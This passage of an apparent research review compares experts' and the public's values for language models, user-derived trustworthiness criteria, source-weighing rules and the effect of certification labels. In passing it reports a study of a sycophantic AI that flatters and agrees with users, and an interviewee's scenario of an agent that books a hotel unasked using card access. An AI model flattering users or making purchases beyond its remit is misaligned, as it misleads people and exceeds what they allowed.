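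Most people in both groups were opposed (64 per cent of practitioners and 90 per cent of the public). Loakman and Lin report an effect size of 0.267, using a measure that compares every practitioner with every member of the public. This means that a randomly chosen practitioner would give a more permissive answer than a randomly chosen member of the public about 63 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50 per cent.

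A difference of this size could still matter a great deal in a committee that works by consensus. If a working group held the same views as these practitioners, nearly a third of its members would favour training without consent, compared with about one in 25 if it held the public's views. Nearly a third is probably enough to sustain opposition to a clause requiring consent.

Loakman and Lin suggest two reasons for the difference. Practitioners know how slow and expensive it is to trace rights holders and obtain licences, and building models faster may also raise their pay or help their careers. A committee would want their knowledge of licensing, but the possible personal gain is a conflict of interest, and the survey cannot separate the two. Loakman and Lin discuss the answers mainly as opinions about copyright, although the question did not mention it. Someone might instead object on privacy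 grounds to a company using her holiday posts.

The sample is another reason for caution. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and SurveySwap, a website for exchanging survey responses. Most respondents were European, and 30 per cent of the public group worked in technology outside AI. Loakman and Lin found no statistically significant difference between these technology workers and the rest of the public group. The true gap might be wider or narrower than 27 points, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to sampling alone.

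### What users complain about

To learn what bothers users without surveying them, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2025. They used a language model to identify the problems people described and sort them into seven characteristics of trustworthy AI defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

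Of 32,302 reported problems, 58 per cent concerned whether the chatbot was valid and reliable, a category that covers invented facts, inconsistent answers and misunderstood requests. Accountability and transparency made up 16 per cent, security and resilience 9 per cent, safety 6 per cent, fairness 4.5 per cent, privacy 3.9 per cent and explainability 1.2 per cent.

Users care about privacy as well as accuracy. Most of the public respondents in Jakesch and colleagues' study put privacy among their top five values, and majorities put it ahead of performance when the two conflicted. But people complain about the problems they can see. An invented court case is obvious once someone looks it up, while a user whose conversations end up in training data may never find out. Similarly, someone using a model in a second language can't see that other people get better answers. Li and colleagues also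 describe fairness, privacy and explainability as risks that users often don't see. A committee that ranked its work by the number of complaints would therefore give the least attention to the harms that are hardest for users to detect.

The shares also depend on NIST's categories. One user complained that Google's chatbot Gemini was far too confident about racism in the West. Li and colleagues count this overconfidence as a problem of validity and reliability, but a user who thinks fairness means presenting a range of opinions might well call it unfair. They put the complaint that Gemini had no convenient app icon under accountability and transparency. The language model's sorting matched the researchers' own labels for 87 per cent of 200 examples. That is accurate enough to establish that reliability dominates, but the error rate is larger than the individual shares of fairness, privacy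 and explainability, so those figures are rough.

Even so, unlike the surveys, the study covers language models specifically and records trade-offs that users face in practice. One Gemini user reported that opting out of having conversations used for training also meant losing the chat history, which made the product "effectively unusable". If this user allows the training, a company could easily mistake that for a lack of interest in privacy.

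### Disagreement inside each group

On some questions, people within each group differ more than experts and the public do on average. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts at private companies. That 21-point gap is about five times the gap between experts and the public on the same question. Experts also differed by gender, with 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country.

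The public is also divided, so a committee that exactly matched the average American would still differ from many Americans. In Jakesch and colleagues' regression, being Black raised the importance rating for fairness by 0.08 and being a woman raised it by 0.05, while being a practitioner lowered it by 0.06.

How researchers find their experts can matter just as much. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 33 per cent of practitioners took a favourable view of AI's impact on society over the next ten years, while 56 per cent of Pew's experts expected a positive impact on the US over 20 years. The questions differ somewhat, but the 23-point gap between the two samples of specialists is the same as the gap between Loakman and Lin's practitioners and their public. Specialists were more optimistic than the public in both surveys, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure, but its size remains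 uncertain.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the public's views with those of people who have more power than a typical practitioner. The researchers extracted hopes and fears from *Time* magazine's interviews with the hundred people on its 2023 list of influential figures in AI. They then showed pairs of these hopes and fears to 330 Americans, a sample balanced by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and asked which they would rather spend money on. The researchers used these choices to create a ranking and scored different kinds of influential people against it. A score of 0 meant that the public ranked a group's concerns at the top, and 0.5 was no better than chance.

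Influential people under 38 had priorities closest to the public's, followed by academics and non-billionaires. Those over 38 were furthest away. The priorities of influential women and people of colour were a poor match for those of women and people of colour in the public, so a shared background did not guarantee shared priorities.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the public answered a structured questionnaire, while the influential people were talking to journalists about their own work without being asked to rank anything. The public could also rank only hopes and fears that influential people had already expressed. Moreira and colleagues separately collected the public's own hopes and fears, and reduced employment was the most common theme in both groups. They also found that influential people stressed regulation and suggest that this may deflect attention from commercial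 motives, but such interviews cannot establish a motive.

### Practitioners as a stand-in for standards writers

None of these studies was designed to sample the people who write technical standards. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of their 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at one large technology company. Pew's experts were conference authors and presenters, and Anthropic surveyed its own employees. Some respondents may sit on standards committees, but the studies do not report their answers separately.

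Moreira and colleagues considered using people closer to public rule-making, from a United Nations advisory body on AI and a working party on AI governance at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They chose the *Time* list instead because it covered more sectors and included more people with money and corporate power. Only five of the 39 UN advisers and one of the 14 members of the OECD working party were also on the *Time* list, so the people who are influential in AI and the people who help to govern it are largely different groups.

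It is therefore unclear whether standards writers are closer to the public than practitioners are, or further away. Pew's figures suggest that a committee drawn mostly from companies would trust companies more than a committee of academics would. Including a consumer organisation such as ANEC, which helped with the European quality management standard, might have the opposite effect.

Practitioners' values also may not predict their decisions. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision. They presented dilemmas built around Jakesch and colleagues' twelve values and asked participants to explain their answers. One dilemma was whether an agent should use aggressive but legal tactics. Most participants rarely mentioned the values. Many reasoned from the law, company policy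 or what the customer wanted. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Others relied on technical safeguards and human review. A few argued in openly moral terms, including a product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

Eleven interviews are too few to establish how common each way of reasoning is. But if people who build AI argue mostly from their employer's obligations and customers, an engineer whose company sends her to a standards committee may well do the same. She might rank privacy first in an anonymous survey, then oppose a privacy clause in the meeting because it would be expensive for her company.

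## What do users say when asked for their own criteria?

A survey can show that users put privacy ahead of performance without showing what a chatbot would have to do to respect their privacy. In a study published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in April 2025, Benk and colleagues asked users for the criteria behind words like "privacy". They searched the literature for principles, interviewed 12 people about what the principles meant to them, and then had 379 people rate and compare the results.

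### From 13 principles to 68 criteria

Users had no part in the first step. Four researchers reviewed a selection of articles on AI and kept the 13 high-level standards that came up most often: privacy, safety, security, accountability, transparency, fairness, performance, robustness, explainability, auditability, autonomy, sustainability and user experience. Benk and colleagues call their approach "bottom-up", but that describes only how they added detail to these standards, which came from experts.

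The 12 interviewees had all used language models before. Six were students, four of them in psychology. The others were a teacher, a social worker, a musician, a private banker, a television producer and a healthcare worker. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Interviewees first described the opportunities and difficulties they saw in language models, then received a short briefing on uses and risks. Next, they explained what several of the high-level standards meant to them before seeing formal definitions from the literature. This order was sensible, since people who have just read an expert's definition of fairness will probably repeat it. Finally, each interviewee named the criteria a chatbot would have to meet for four to six of the standards.

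The researchers paraphrased the answers, restated them in more general terms and merged them in two rounds. This left 68 individual standards. Accountability and robustness had the fewest, with four each, and user experience had the most, with eight.

Users' categories can differ considerably from an engineer's. Interviewees' four criteria for accountability were that the roles and duties of users, developers and providers are clearly defined, that people can challenge an answer through a human contact, that they can find out who is responsible for what, and that the model tells the truth. An engineer would probably file truthfulness under accuracy and test it there, so a document on accountability might never mention it. Interviewees' criteria for safety included unbiased output and the handling of their data. Someone who works on preventing a model from giving dangerous instructions might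 not recognise either as a safety requirement.

The 68 criteria contain fewer than 68 separate ideas, because some recur. "Transparent information" appears under privacy, safety, security, accountability and transparency, but its content changes. Under security it means information about the provider, and under accountability it covers the user's own responsibilities.

The list is probably also incomplete. If 12 people each discussed four to six of the 13 standards, on average only about four or five people discussed each one. If one user in five has a particular criterion for fairness, a random group of five users would include nobody with that criterion about a third of the time.

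### Privacy, safety and security come first

For the survey, Benk and colleagues recruited 384 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 379 after checking for careless answers. The respondents' average age was 38, and 47 per cent were women. Nearly half used language models mainly to ask questions, and about a quarter mainly to generate content. Eight people said they experimented with the models but did not yet trust them with real tasks.

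Respondents read definitions of the 13 high-level standards, ranked them by importance and rated each from 1 to 100. Privacy received the highest average rating (87.3), followed by safety (86.6) and security (86.0). Accountability (77.4), fairness (77.0) and performance (75.8) formed a second group. Sustainability came last (61.4), though still above the middle of the scale.

The order within each group means little. With 379 respondents, the average for privacy has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.7 points, and only 1.3 points separate first place from third. The drop of almost nine points from security to accountability is much too large to be sampling error. Many respondents must have answered at or near 100 for the top three, because one standard deviation above the average for privacy would be 104. Respondents who give several standards 100 can't show which of those they care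 about most.

The near-tie at the top may have another cause. The interviewees thought about safety and security mainly in terms of data protection. If survey respondents did the same, despite having read the definitions, then three of the 13 ratings partly measure a single concern about personal data, and a committee would be mistaken to count them as three separate mandates.

Jakesch and colleagues found a similar near-tie between fairness and performance when they made a representative sample of Americans choose between the two. But performance looks much less important here than in the Reddit complaints collected by Li and colleagues, where reliability dominated. Importance ratings and complaint counts measure different things, and users may rate performance lower because they take it for granted until it fails. The complaints also varied by product. Users associated GPT more with safety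 and fairness problems, Gemini with privacy, and Claude with security and resilience. A survey about language models in general averages over these differences, and a respondent's rating for privacy may depend on which chatbot she had in mind.

The choice of list also matters, because a survey can only identify users' top priority among the items researchers include. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* offered principles from AI ethics. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) used a different set of attributes, of which the most important to respondents were expertise, predictability, ease of use and transparency, while human-likeness and general reputation mattered least. Ease of use resembles user experience, which was not among the six highest-rated standards in *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*.

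### How much can 76 answers show?

In the second half of the survey, respondents compared pairs of individual standards that belonged to the same high-level standard. Under security, for example, a respondent might choose whether "system security" or "anonymity" seemed more important for language models. Each standard came with a definition based on the interviews. Each respondent made 30 choices from a balanced and partly random selection of pairs, which gave an average of 76 answers per pair.

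The paper's introduction reports 348 respondents, but this seems to be a mistake. Dividing 68 criteria among 13 standards produces at least 145 pairs, so 348 people making 30 choices each could supply at most 72 answers per pair on average. With 379 people, 76 answers per pair is about right.

An average of 76 answers per pair is a small sample. Even if users in general were evenly split on a pair, a sample of 76 would usually differ somewhat from 50 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 76), or about 11 percentage points either way, so any result between roughly 39 and 61 per cent is compatible with a tie.

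All six comparisons for accountability fall in this range. The largest lead was 59 per cent to 41 (45 people to 31), for being able to contest an answer over having clear responsibilities. Benk and colleagues conclude that respondents did not lean strongly towards any of the four criteria. That is fair, but the sample was too small to show that users value all four equally. The researchers would have needed about 240 answers for the pair, about three times as many as they had, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true split of 59 to 41.

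The results for fairness are only slightly clearer. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* reports heightened agreement on the importance of "equal output". Users preferred equal output to careful selection of training data by 66 per cent to 34, but preferred content moderation to equal output by 62 to 38. Equal output's leads over equal access, accessibility and plurality of opinion were all within the margin. On average across its five comparisons, equal output was preferred 55 per cent of the time, against 54 for equal access. A committee that wanted to build its fairness test around equal output, so that learners of English get answers as good as everyone else's, would find some support here, but little reason to prefer it to equal access.

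The fairness results also form a cycle. Respondents preferred equal output to plurality of opinion, plurality of opinion to content moderation, and content moderation to equal output. Different people judged different pairs, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The cycle could be due to chance or to an error in a single published figure.

The paper gives detailed results for privacy, accountability, transparency and fairness, which together make 37 comparisons. Even if users had no preferences, about two of these would be likely to fall outside the 11-point margin by chance. Seven are at least 18 points from an even split, which chance is unlikely to explain. Three of those seven concern transparency, and they are the firmest result of the comparisons. Respondents preferred information about how their data are handled to information about the developer (84 per cent), the system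 (81 per cent) and its output (just under 80 per cent). Much technical work on transparency aims to explain why a model gave a particular answer, but these respondents would much rather know how their data are handled.

### A contradiction in the privacy results

The other four large differences all concern the place of "transparent information" among the criteria for privacy, and here the paper contradicts itself.

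According to the text, respondents thought data protection through a user login served their privacy better than transparent information about how their data are used. The grid of detailed results appears to contradict this. By the general rule for reading the grid, each cell gives the percentage of respondents who preferred the criterion in the row to the one in the column. The cell with transparent information in its row and data protection in its column contains 72.4 per cent, so on that reading 55 of 76 people chose transparent information, the opposite of the text's claim.

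By the same rule, transparent information also beat data handling (75 per cent), anonymity (75 per cent) and user rights (68 per cent). If the privacy grid is the wrong way round, transparent information lost all four comparisons by the same margins. It is therefore either the clear favourite or the clear last choice among the five privacy criteria.

The transparency grid follows the same rule, and its numbers agree with the text. The rule is therefore probably correct, although someone could still have reversed the privacy grid alone. The privacy grid also fits the paper's wider conclusions better than the sentence does, since Benk and colleagues report a strong preference for transparent information and think users need it before they can verify other standards. They also made smaller mistakes, such as swapping the references to the transparency and fairness grids. So the sentence is more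 likely to be wrong than the grid, but only the original responses could show which is.

The answer would matter in practice, because a committee would focus on access controls if it read only the text and write rules on disclosure if it read only the grid.

Even if the grid is right, it doesn't show that users would rather be told about their data than have it protected, because the criterion covered only data protection *through user login*. A login keeps out strangers but not the company. The musician among the interviewees said that a login or an account could help, but that "all of that 'just' increases my trust", without letting anyone verify that the company keeps its promise. Even a respondent who cared only about protection could reasonably find a login unimpressive. To find out whether people prefer disclosure to protection, researchers would have to offer a stronger form of protection,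 such as a guarantee that the company never stores the conversation.

### Audits, accountability and a change of mind

Interviewees knew most about privacy and data and were largely uncertain about accountability and auditability. One did not know where to find out who is responsible for a model or how to contest its output. The private banker said about audits, "I can't really imagine what it's about", then asked who controls the whole process and what criteria are used to check the systems.

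Benk and colleagues rightly treat this as a gap in users' knowledge, but the banker's questions were good. A user who asks who controls an audit has understood the main difficulty, even without knowing the terminology. Experts would also have had trouble answering these questions at the time. The EU's first harmonised standard for AI did not come until two years later.

The teacher said that their answer would have been explainability and privacy before the discussion, but was accountability afterwards. The paper reports that some other interviewees also changed their views, but doesn't give a number.

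The survey's respondents received definitions and a short briefing, but did not discuss the standards with anyone. The whole questionnaire took about 13 minutes, including the ranking, 13 ratings and 30 comparisons, so people had less than 20 seconds for each judgement. They rated accountability about ten points below privacy. If talking about accountability tends to make people value it more, that rating was a first impression that might not last. But an interviewer who spends an hour asking about accountability also implies that it matters, which may have influenced the teacher. Researchers could test this by having half of a large sample discuss the standards and the other half discuss something else, then comparing their ratings.

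Some concerns did not fit the list of 13 standards. One psychology student worried about people who ask ChatGPT about every area of life and stop thinking for themselves, and about what this would do to later generations. More than half of the Americans in Anthropic's survey had a similar fear. The social worker imagined asking a model to look for a hotel and finding that it had booked one immediately, because it had access to the credit card. This is plausible, since companies now sell AI agents that can make purchases. Several interviewees also felt that they had no real choice. "Ultimately, I am at the mercy of others and have to trust," the musician said. Benk and colleagues put these remarks under a separate heading for concerns and wishes. Survey respondents never rated dependence or unwanted purchases, because neither was on the list.

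### No experts, trade-offs or subgroups

The paper's title refers to a gap between experts and users, but the researchers surveyed only users. They infer from the variety of the interviewees' answers and from earlier research on experts that users' expectations may not match existing criteria. They could have measured the gap directly by asking people who draft standards to make the same 30 choices. The drafters might, for instance, have ranked information about data handling just as highly as users did, in which case the problem would be communication, not priorities.

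Respondents also never had to trade one high-level standard against another, because every pair came from a single standard. No one had to choose between equal output and data protection, for example, which can conflict in a fairness test. Benk and colleagues leave such trade-offs to later research. The ratings don't measure them either. A person who rates privacy 87 and fairness 77 has not said how much unfairness she would accept for a given amount of privacy, and she may never have thought about it.

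The researchers did not analyse whether priorities differed by gender or age, and they acknowledge that the interview group may not have been representative. They could not have learned much about these differences from the pairwise choices anyway, because splitting 76 answers into two equal groups leaves 38 in each, with a margin of error of about 16 points. They do not state which countries the survey respondents lived in, so it is unclear which public the averages describe. The study did not cover people who are affected by language models but don't use them.

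For a committee, then, the list of criteria is more useful than the scores, because drafters can use it even if the percentages are off by ten points. They can check whether their text covers each of the 68 items and whether they have a reason for leaving any out.

### Rules for weighing information

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) wrote three rules themselves and asked users whether they agreed with them. The rules apply when a chatbot has an answer from its training, searches the web and finds a source that contradicts that answer.

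The first rule is that the chatbot should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. The second is that it should change its answer more when the source brings it closer to the truth. In the example given to respondents, a chatbot answers that Africa has 50 countries, when the true number is 54. It should move further towards a source that gives 53 than towards one that gives 40. The third rule is that a chatbot whose answer is already correct should keep it.

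The 299 respondents were American chatbot users recruited through Prolific, with quotas to match the US population by age and sex. They first read a short passage about how chatbots use web searches, and the researchers screened out anyone who then failed either of two comprehension questions. Respondents rated on nine-point scales how much they agreed with each rule and how they would react if they learned that a chatbot had broken it. The table gives the share who answered above the midpoint.

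| Rule | Agree with it | Would trust a chatbot that broke it less | Would use that chatbot less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer more for reliable sources | 96% | 83% | 84% |
| Change the answer more when that brings it closer to the truth | 93% | 88% | 86% |
| Keep a correct answer | 84% | 74% | 76% |

The figures for the first rule come only from the second of two rounds, with 144 people, because after the first round Ashkinaze and colleagues found an inconsistency in the example's wording. In the first round 91 per cent had agreed, so the inconsistency made little difference.

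The near-unanimous agreement is less impressive because few people would say that a chatbot should move away from the truth, and respondents did not have to accept slower answers or a higher price in return. Users are more likely to disagree about who decides which sources are reliable. The researchers asked about this, offering researchers, professional fact-checkers, technology companies, the government and ordinary users as possible answers, but the paper does not report the responses. Respondents had also just read a note explaining that the study measured reliability by averaging many organisations' ratings, and that these ratings agree with those of bipartisan panels. The note may have settled the question for them in advance.

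A chatbot cannot simply obey the second and third rules. To keep its correct answers, for example, it would first have to know which ones are correct. But a tester who knows the true answers can use these rules to grade the chatbot, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did.

They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named news site gave a different figure, and recorded how far the model moved. In the basic test, the more reliable of two sites moved a model further only 51 or 52 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Models responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity as to its reliability, though weakly to both. The models differed widely on the third rule. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53 per cent. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures don't describe current products. But newer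 and larger models in the test did not consistently handle sources better than older and smaller ones, so we shouldn't assume the problem went away by itself. Asking a model to rate the source's reliability before answering helped.

The rule about reliable sources meets both conditions in ISO and IEC's definition of trustworthiness, because users expect it and a tester can verify it. Few of the 68 criteria from the interviews meet both yet. Before a tester could verify "equal output", there would have to be an agreed measure of quality and a list of the groups to compare, and "responsible output" would need much more. But the rule about sources is precise at the expense of breadth. It covers a narrow piece of behaviour that researchers chose, and no one knows whether users would have brought it up themselves.

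Ashkinaze and colleagues also looked for the demographic differences that the earlier study left out. Age, gender, education, income and political party, together with the survey round, explained on average only 6 per cent of the variation in answers. The most consistent difference was that people aged 55 and over reacted more strongly to violations than those under 35. For the rule about reliable sources, the gap was about one point on the nine-point scale. For rules this general, a committee would lose little by treating users as one group. This may not hold for fairness, where Jakesch and colleagues found differences by politics, gender and ethnicity.

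### Stated criteria and actual trust

Both groups of researchers asked people what they thought they wanted, and Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked what they thought they would do. Ashkinaze and colleagues write that their three rules are relevant to real user behaviour, but they measured intentions, moments after respondents had endorsed each rule. People who have just agreed strongly with a principle will find it awkward to say that a violation wouldn't bother them.

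People's actual trust may have sources other than the criteria they state. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that trust in chatbots often comes from mental shortcuts that reduce uncertainty and effort rather than from informed judgement. It contrasts this with the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which date from before conversational systems became common. The findings of *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* fit this argument. Its respondents trusted ChatGPT to summarise, write code and look things up, but not to cite references. Yet how well they thought it handled references strongly predicted how much they trusted it overall, which the paper interprets as a sign of over-reliance on confident output. Frequent users trusted it more, while people with a deeper technical understanding were more cautious.

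If trust works this way, a company could win it with a fluent, convenient product that fails most of the 68 criteria, so a chatbot's popularity is poor evidence that it meets them. The criteria are still useful to a committee, which needs to know what people expect even when they don't remember to check for it.

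## Would clearer information for users close the gap?

The least disruptive remedy is to keep the standards as they are and explain them better. Committees could keep their members and methods, and companies would only have to tell users more. Benk and colleagues recommend this as part of the answer, and argue that how users are informed about a criterion should depend on when, if ever, they can check it themselves.

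### What users can check, and when

Economists sort goods by how easily a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can check the size of a shirt before paying for it (search), finds out whether a restaurant is good by eating there (experience), and may never learn whether a car really needed the repair a mechanic recommended (credence). Benk and colleagues propose sorting users' criteria for language models in the same way. They give an example of each type and call the scheme preliminary. Here it is applied to five criteria for a chatbot:

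| Criterion | Type | Suitable channel |
|---|---|---|
| The company's policy names the other firms that receive users' conversations | Search | A short privacy notice before sign-up |
| A user can reach a person to challenge an answer | Experience | A contact link beside each answer |
| The chatbot marks answers it is unsure about | Experience | A marker in the answer itself |
| The company deletes conversations when it has promised to | Credence | An audit by outsiders with access to the company's systems, reported through a label |
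| Learners of English get answers as good as fluent speakers get | Credence | Outside tests, with published results for each group |

The first and fourth criteria both concern personal data. Benk and colleagues class anonymity as a search criterion because users can look it up in a provider's policies or certifications. That seems too generous. A user can read a policy and still not know whether the company follows it, so many privacy criteria that look like search criteria are credence criteria in practice. One of their interviewees, a private banker, doubted promises to delete data and asked for a certification label.

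The type also depends on who is using the chatbot. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dosage immediately, while a patient may never find out. Credence criteria are probably common for AI in general, since users often cannot verify quality before or after use, as *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) points out.

Benk and colleagues suggest that developers could turn some credence criteria into experience criteria, for instance by warning users that output may be biased under certain conditions. Such a warning might make a user more careful, but it would not help her tell which answers are biased.

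Information inside the chat has other limits. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) reviews 60 papers on tools meant to give users more control. Some of these tools display confidence scores or help users check facts, which assumes that people can interpret the information and have time to act on it. It is often unclear whether users benefit from such features or ignore them. Most explanations also cover only one answer, so they cannot reveal whether a model is biased overall. According to Belosevic, some studies suggest that people make better decisions with an outside reference such as Wikipedia than with the model's own explanation.

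### Do certification labels change trust?

For credence criteria, Benk and colleagues suggest certification labels, which let users rely on a recognised third party. Several of the same researchers had already tested this idea in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023). They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss residents, a sample that matched the census by age and gender. They used the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, a real label for digital services in general. To earn it, a company has to pass an outside audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction.

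Each respondent chose one high-stakes scenario (medical diagnosis, hiring or a loan decision) and one low-stakes scenario (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100, learned about the label, then rated the same AI again as if it had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose too, and 81 per cent said they would prefer an AI with a label.

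The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Respondents had also just spent several minutes reading about the label and could easily have guessed what the researchers expected, so some of the increase may reflect that guess.

Later experiments compared separate groups, with mixed results. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, found that trust seals generally made no difference but increased trust among participants who trusted the issuing institution. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* also suggests that the issuer matters. Its interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess, and one suggested an NGO.

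de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found much larger effects. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that uses a fictional AI system, MyJob, to screen applicants. Those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label rated MyJob's competence almost one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not. A second experiment, with 232 people, used the same system and label, and the difference was about two points. The size of the effect is therefore quite unstable. Both samples came from social media and direct messages, and most participants lived in Germany.

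The third experiment is the most informative because its 846 participants came from a sample designed to represent the UK population. The label raised competence ratings by about 0.8 points. The comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which may have lowered that group's ratings and made the label look more effective. The label worked about equally well for high-stakes and low-stakes systems. Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger increase for high-stakes systems, perhaps because trust in the low-stakes ones was already high.

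Labels probably increase stated trust, at least when people believe the issuer. But people may not understand what a label certifies. Of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, 11 indicated that the label's definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two indicated this for "fair user interaction". So a fairness label could make users more confident that a system is fair in their own sense without narrowing the interpretation gap. Users might also misread "reliability". The label's criteria for it include keeping the service running, while a chatbot user might think it means that the answers are correct.

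### Does the trust follow quality?

The labels in these experiments were not based on the quality of the systems. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, assigned them at random. One hundred people in Germany and Austria rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some of which had a traffic-light label showing low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Participants read that the colour reflected seven criteria from the European Commission, but the products had not actually been scored. Trust, intention to use and the price people would pay all rose with the level on the label.

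People who rated their own AI skills more highly responded more strongly to the label, trusting "high" products more and "low" products less. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample. If it holds, teaching people about AI could make them more attentive to labels without making them better at spotting empty ones.

Pfeuffer also found that people rated unlabelled products much like those with an intermediate label. This supports using labels with several levels. With a simple pass label, users can't tell whether an unlabelled product failed the audit or never applied for one. A graded label at least shows which of the assessed products are poor.

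In the second experiment in *Beyond Black Boxes*, participants whose label also listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI trusted MyJob more than those who saw the plain label, although the list contained no results for MyJob. Labels also raised a measure of emotional trust that included the statement "MyJob cares about my well-being," which an audit probably could not establish about software for sorting job applications.

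In the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified the labelled system, which gave them good reason to trust it more. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, the participants' judgement was justified, but nobody could say whether it was accurate, because the system did not exist.

Whether such trust is accurate in real life depends on how well the audit separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose half of all chatbots answer learners of English as well as they answer fluent speakers. If an audit passes 90 per cent of those chatbots and 30 per cent of the others, then 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent, of the labelled chatbots answer both groups equally well. If it passes 90 per cent of both kinds, the figure is 50 per cent, the same as without a label, yet users see the same label in both cases. To find out whether labels help people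 trust the right systems, researchers would have to test real systems of known quality, with labels from a real audit, and see whether users rely more on the better ones.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, reviews earlier research suggesting a "trust tipping point". Labels increased trust in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness, but not in those above it. If this applies to chatbots, the companies with the least trustworthy products have the most to gain from a lenient certifier. The review also cites studies in which labels had no effect.

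Schlicker and colleagues warn that people who overestimate a system's trustworthiness may also be less vigilant. The AI vendor OwnYourAI summarizes an experiment in which people, before using a system, trusted certified systems more than uncertified ones (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant about them (3.67 against 3.87). This is weak evidence because the differences are small and the account is second-hand.

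Warnings about a real fault have the opposite problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, meaning one that tended to flatter users and agree with them. A label disclosing this reduced moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would trust the system less than someone who didn't about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect. People felt just as understood and cared for with the label, and it had little effect on how much the AI's advice influenced them. If this result is typical, an accurate label can change what people think of a chatbot without doing much to protect them from it.

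Labels can also affect competing products. De Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted an unlabelled system less if they had seen a labelled one. A small company that cannot afford an audit could therefore lose users even if its chatbot is as good as its rivals'.

### What companies would have to document

Documentation gives users, or people acting for them, some of the evidence behind an assessment, which a label reduces to a symbol. In July 2026 NIST published a draft on such documentation, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It is a "zero draft", which NIST prepares and then hands to standards bodies. NIST took comments until 16 September for a revision that may be the final one. It plans to submit the finished text to the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's SC 42.

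The draft contains one template for describing a dataset and another for describing a model. The model template has eight fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights and restrictions, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. Only the identifying descriptors are compulsory. Governance is recommended and the other six are optional, so a company could conform to the basic template by stating which model it is describing and leaving everything else out. An annex offers a more demanding default version, but organisations may modify or replace it, and use of the whole document is voluntary.

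Results from a test of how well a chatbot answers people learning English would go in the evaluation field, which is optional. No field specifically covers what a company does with users' conversations, although the training field could show whether the company trains models on them.

The draft also covers less than a chatbot user might expect. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the separate filters that many companies use to block harmful output. NIST left whole systems for later because it considers documentation practices for them less mature. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the US advocacy group's objection that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact. This is a good objection for chatbots, because a user sees only the finished product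 and cannot tell whether the model or a filter caused a refusal.

The instructions are for organisations that release AI models and datasets. The intended readers include the general public, but many of the benefits Amironesei and Dunietz describe go to outside developers, who can find a model, decide whether it suits their purpose and build on it. NIST says that industry in particular expects standard formats to save time and effort. For the public, the draft recommends language as plain and concise as feasible, and it suggests separate versions for different audiences. Companies should seek their audience's views "to the extent needed to achieve organizational objectives", possibly by designing the documents with them, so a company whose objectives don't require users' views can skip this step.

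Amironesei and Dunietz say that outsiders may trust a model more if they know its developers went through a documentation process, even if the company never releases the document. They have a sensible reason, which is that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. But outsiders who know about the process only from the company cannot tell whether it changed anything.

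### Transparency for users, as engineers define it

IEEE has gone further than NIST in specifying what ordinary users should receive. Its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, sets six levels. Level 0 means little or no transparency. Level 1 requires accessible general information about how the system operates, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, users can get a brief explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4, they can get a brief explanation of what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 provides a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context.

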